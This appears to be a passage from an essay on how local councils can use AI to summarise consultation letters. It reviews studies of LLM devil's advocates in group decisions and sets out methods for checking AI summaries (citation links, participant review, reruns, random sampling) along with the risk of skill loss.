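Unlike a second adviser, who disagrees only if they see the matter differently, a devil's advocate is assigned to disagree so that a group does not settle on an answer merely because nobody has objected. When a member plays this role, the others often sense that the objections aren't sincere, and the member may worry about being disliked. Giving the role to an AI avoids the second problem, because an AI has no standing in the group to lose.

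Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three, who again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers left Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences out of the training data for RiskComp, the prediction program the groups used. In the experiment's cases, RiskComp was right 37.5 per cent of the time for those defendants and 62.5 per cent for the rest. Members judged each case alone, saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case and voted.

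Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four kinds, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. Each kind argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first view, and either posted three short objections at the start or replied to members throughout.

Of the four kinds of devil's advocate, only the one that argued with members about RiskComp's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was roughly 6 or 7 percentage points, or half a case out of the eight each group judged. It only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and one such result could easily be luck when four kinds of advocate are compared on three main measures. When RiskComp was wrong, no kind of advocate significantly changed how often groups followed it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a devil's advocate raises accuracy, and it does not show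 that one raises the correction rate.

In one group, the advocate asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was the right question, but nobody in the chat had the information to answer it. Other objections were less useful. The advocate sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts missing from the case file, until members made fun of it.

Arguing also had a social downside. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. A council might therefore abandon the version of the procedure that produced the most accurate decisions if it judged the procedure by how the meeting felt.

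Satisfaction can also rise without any sign of better decisions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in South Korea in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder choice. Every group made one decision without AI and one in which GPT-4o (2024) posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

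Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome with the AI than without it (5.0 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale), and so were seniors. How safe people felt speaking up did not change significantly, and juniors still felt far less safe than seniors (4.1 against 6.2). One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. One senior found the AI useful at first but later ignored it. The choices had no right answer, so the study cannot show whether the decisions improved.

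It is doubtful whether dissent written by an AI is independent. An advocate instructed to oppose every recommendation will oppose the right ones as readily as the wrong ones, so the group can learn only from its reasons, and those depend on what it has read. If it works from the same summary as the council, it cannot point out facts the summary omits, such as that forty residents have lost access to the doctor. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the summary, it may also overlook the same things. De Jong and colleagues add that a language model has no stake in the outcome, so its objections can feel artificial, but it can also sound authoritative enough that people accept them too easily.

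Dissent can still be useful when it isn't independent. Human judges became more accurate after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, because each copy had to make the best case for its side. A council could give its AI advocate the original letters and ask it to quote those that count most against the summary. Members could then judge the letters themselves, even if they didn't trust the advocate.

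### Checking the preparation

All these procedures deal with how a group uses the AI's output. To find faults in a summary itself, somebody has to compare it with the originals, and different ways of comparing them catch different faults.

Links from each claim to the letters behind it help readers catch misstated views. A councillor who reads that most shopkeepers favour the closure can open their letters and count. A claim about "most" shopkeepers needs links to every shopkeeper's letter, because a link to one who approves would not lead the councillor to the ten who disapprove. Links cannot reveal an omission, because a view left out of the text has no link.

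Contributors can spot what an AI summary leaves out because they know what they said. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that lets people record small-group conversations on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations and identifies themes, and participants can correct its analysis while they are still in the room. At a citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 people deliberated in seven languages. Chwalisz and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Dembrane, report that each participant received a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it.

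Some facilitators dislike letting an AI sort ideas into themes. One told Chwalisz and colleagues that this work is "the heart of the process", and others saw participants lose energy when an AI did it. Participants may correct a draft more willingly if nobody tells them it is what they said. Review is also harder when people have contributed by letter, and those who reply may not resemble the rest. Consultation Guru points out that analysing a group's views accurately does not make the group representative.

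Rerunning the summary under other settings tests responsiveness. The operator changes one thing at a time, such as the model, the prompt or the order of the letters, and the council looks for differences that could affect its vote. It should also see a rerun with nothing changed, because a model's choice of words is partly random and two runs may differ anyway. Most of the cost is in comparing the versions, since the computing costs little. If the versions differ on a point that matters, the council must look at the letters. Even if they agree, they may all have left out the same thing, because different models tend to make similar errors.

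Reading a random sample of the originals does not depend on any model. If a share *p* of contributors hold a view, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen responses contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a view held by 3 per cent, someone needs to read 99 responses to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, because 0.97^99 is about 0.049.

| Share of contributors who hold the view | Responses to read for a 95% chance of meeting it |
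|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The sample size hardly depends on how many responses there are. At a minute each, 99 responses take less than two hours, whether they are drawn from 2,000 letters or from the 300,000 submissions on New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill.

The 95 per cent chance applies to one view at a time. If ten different views each have 3 per cent support, the chance of finding all ten in 99 responses is only about 60 per cent. A reader may also dismiss a view as an oddity if it appears in only one response, and the chance that a 3 per cent view appears at least twice is about 80 per cent.

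The sample has to come from everything the council received, including what the software filtered out, or the council cannot use it to find filtering mistakes. Campaign responses and other responses need separate samples. In Britain's water review, four campaigns supplied nearly all the responses, so a random sample of 99 would have included only three or four from anyone else.

To find what the summary omits, a councillor needs to list the points in her sample of letters and look for each one in the summary. It is best to make the list before reading the summary, because people who start from an AI's themes may overlook what the themes leave out. Officials at Britain's Department for Transport already read samples to look for missing themes. If the summary doesn't mention that someone has lost access to the doctor, for example, searching all the letters for "doctor" or "surgery" gives a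 first idea of how many people raised the point. The council can then decide whether the summary was right to leave it out.

### Time, routine and loss of skill

Checks use up some of the time that the AI saved. Reading all 2,000 letters at a minute each would take 33 hours. If nine councillors each read the same 99, they spend about 15 hours in total, nearly half of the time saved. If they divide the 99 and pool their lists, they spend less than two hours in total, but each has then read only 11 letters. Dividing the letters is enough to test the summary. Having everyone read all 99 also gives every member some knowledge of the letters that did not come through the AI.

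Checks can become a routine that nobody takes seriously. Skitka's "Verify" labels had no effect, and Consult's reviewers often spent only seconds on an answer. The risk is greater when the AI is good, because people who keep finding no mistakes stop looking. A council could test itself by having an official occasionally put a known mistake into a practice summary. This would show whether anyone still catches mistakes and give a rough correction rate.

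Checking also takes skill, and people may lose skills they no longer use. Chwalisz and colleagues compare the abilities that deliberation needs, such as weighing evidence and listening to opponents, to muscles that weaken without exercise. They borrow the scientist David Krakauer's test of whether an ability remains once the tool is gone. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without it. By this test, participants lose almost no ability when AI transcribes or translates for them, but when it makes sense of the discussion for them, they lose the practice they came for. Chwalisz and colleagues concede that the evidence of harm is not yet fully established and that most of it concerns individuals, not groups.

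The best measurements so far of how people perform after losing AI help come from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the largest experiment, 585 Americans worked on fractions, and about half of them could ask GPT-5 (2025), which had the solutions. After 11 problems the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more alone. People who had used it got 71 per cent of these right, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had it. An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap (57 against 74 per cent), but its method of excluding weak participants probably inflated it. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse once the AI was gone.

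How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. The groups had done equally well on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so another difference between them may explain the gap.

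Fifteen minutes of fractions, with no reward for right answers, is very different from years on a council. Some of the drop may also have come from annoyance at losing the AI rather than a loss of ability. AI can also teach, as it did with the medical students who practised on lung scans. But no one has yet followed a committee for several years to see whether its members can still find the weak point in a pile of letters. A council that wants to keep that ability could decide one small matter each year from the original documents alone, and then ask for the AI's summary to see what the council and the AI had each missed.
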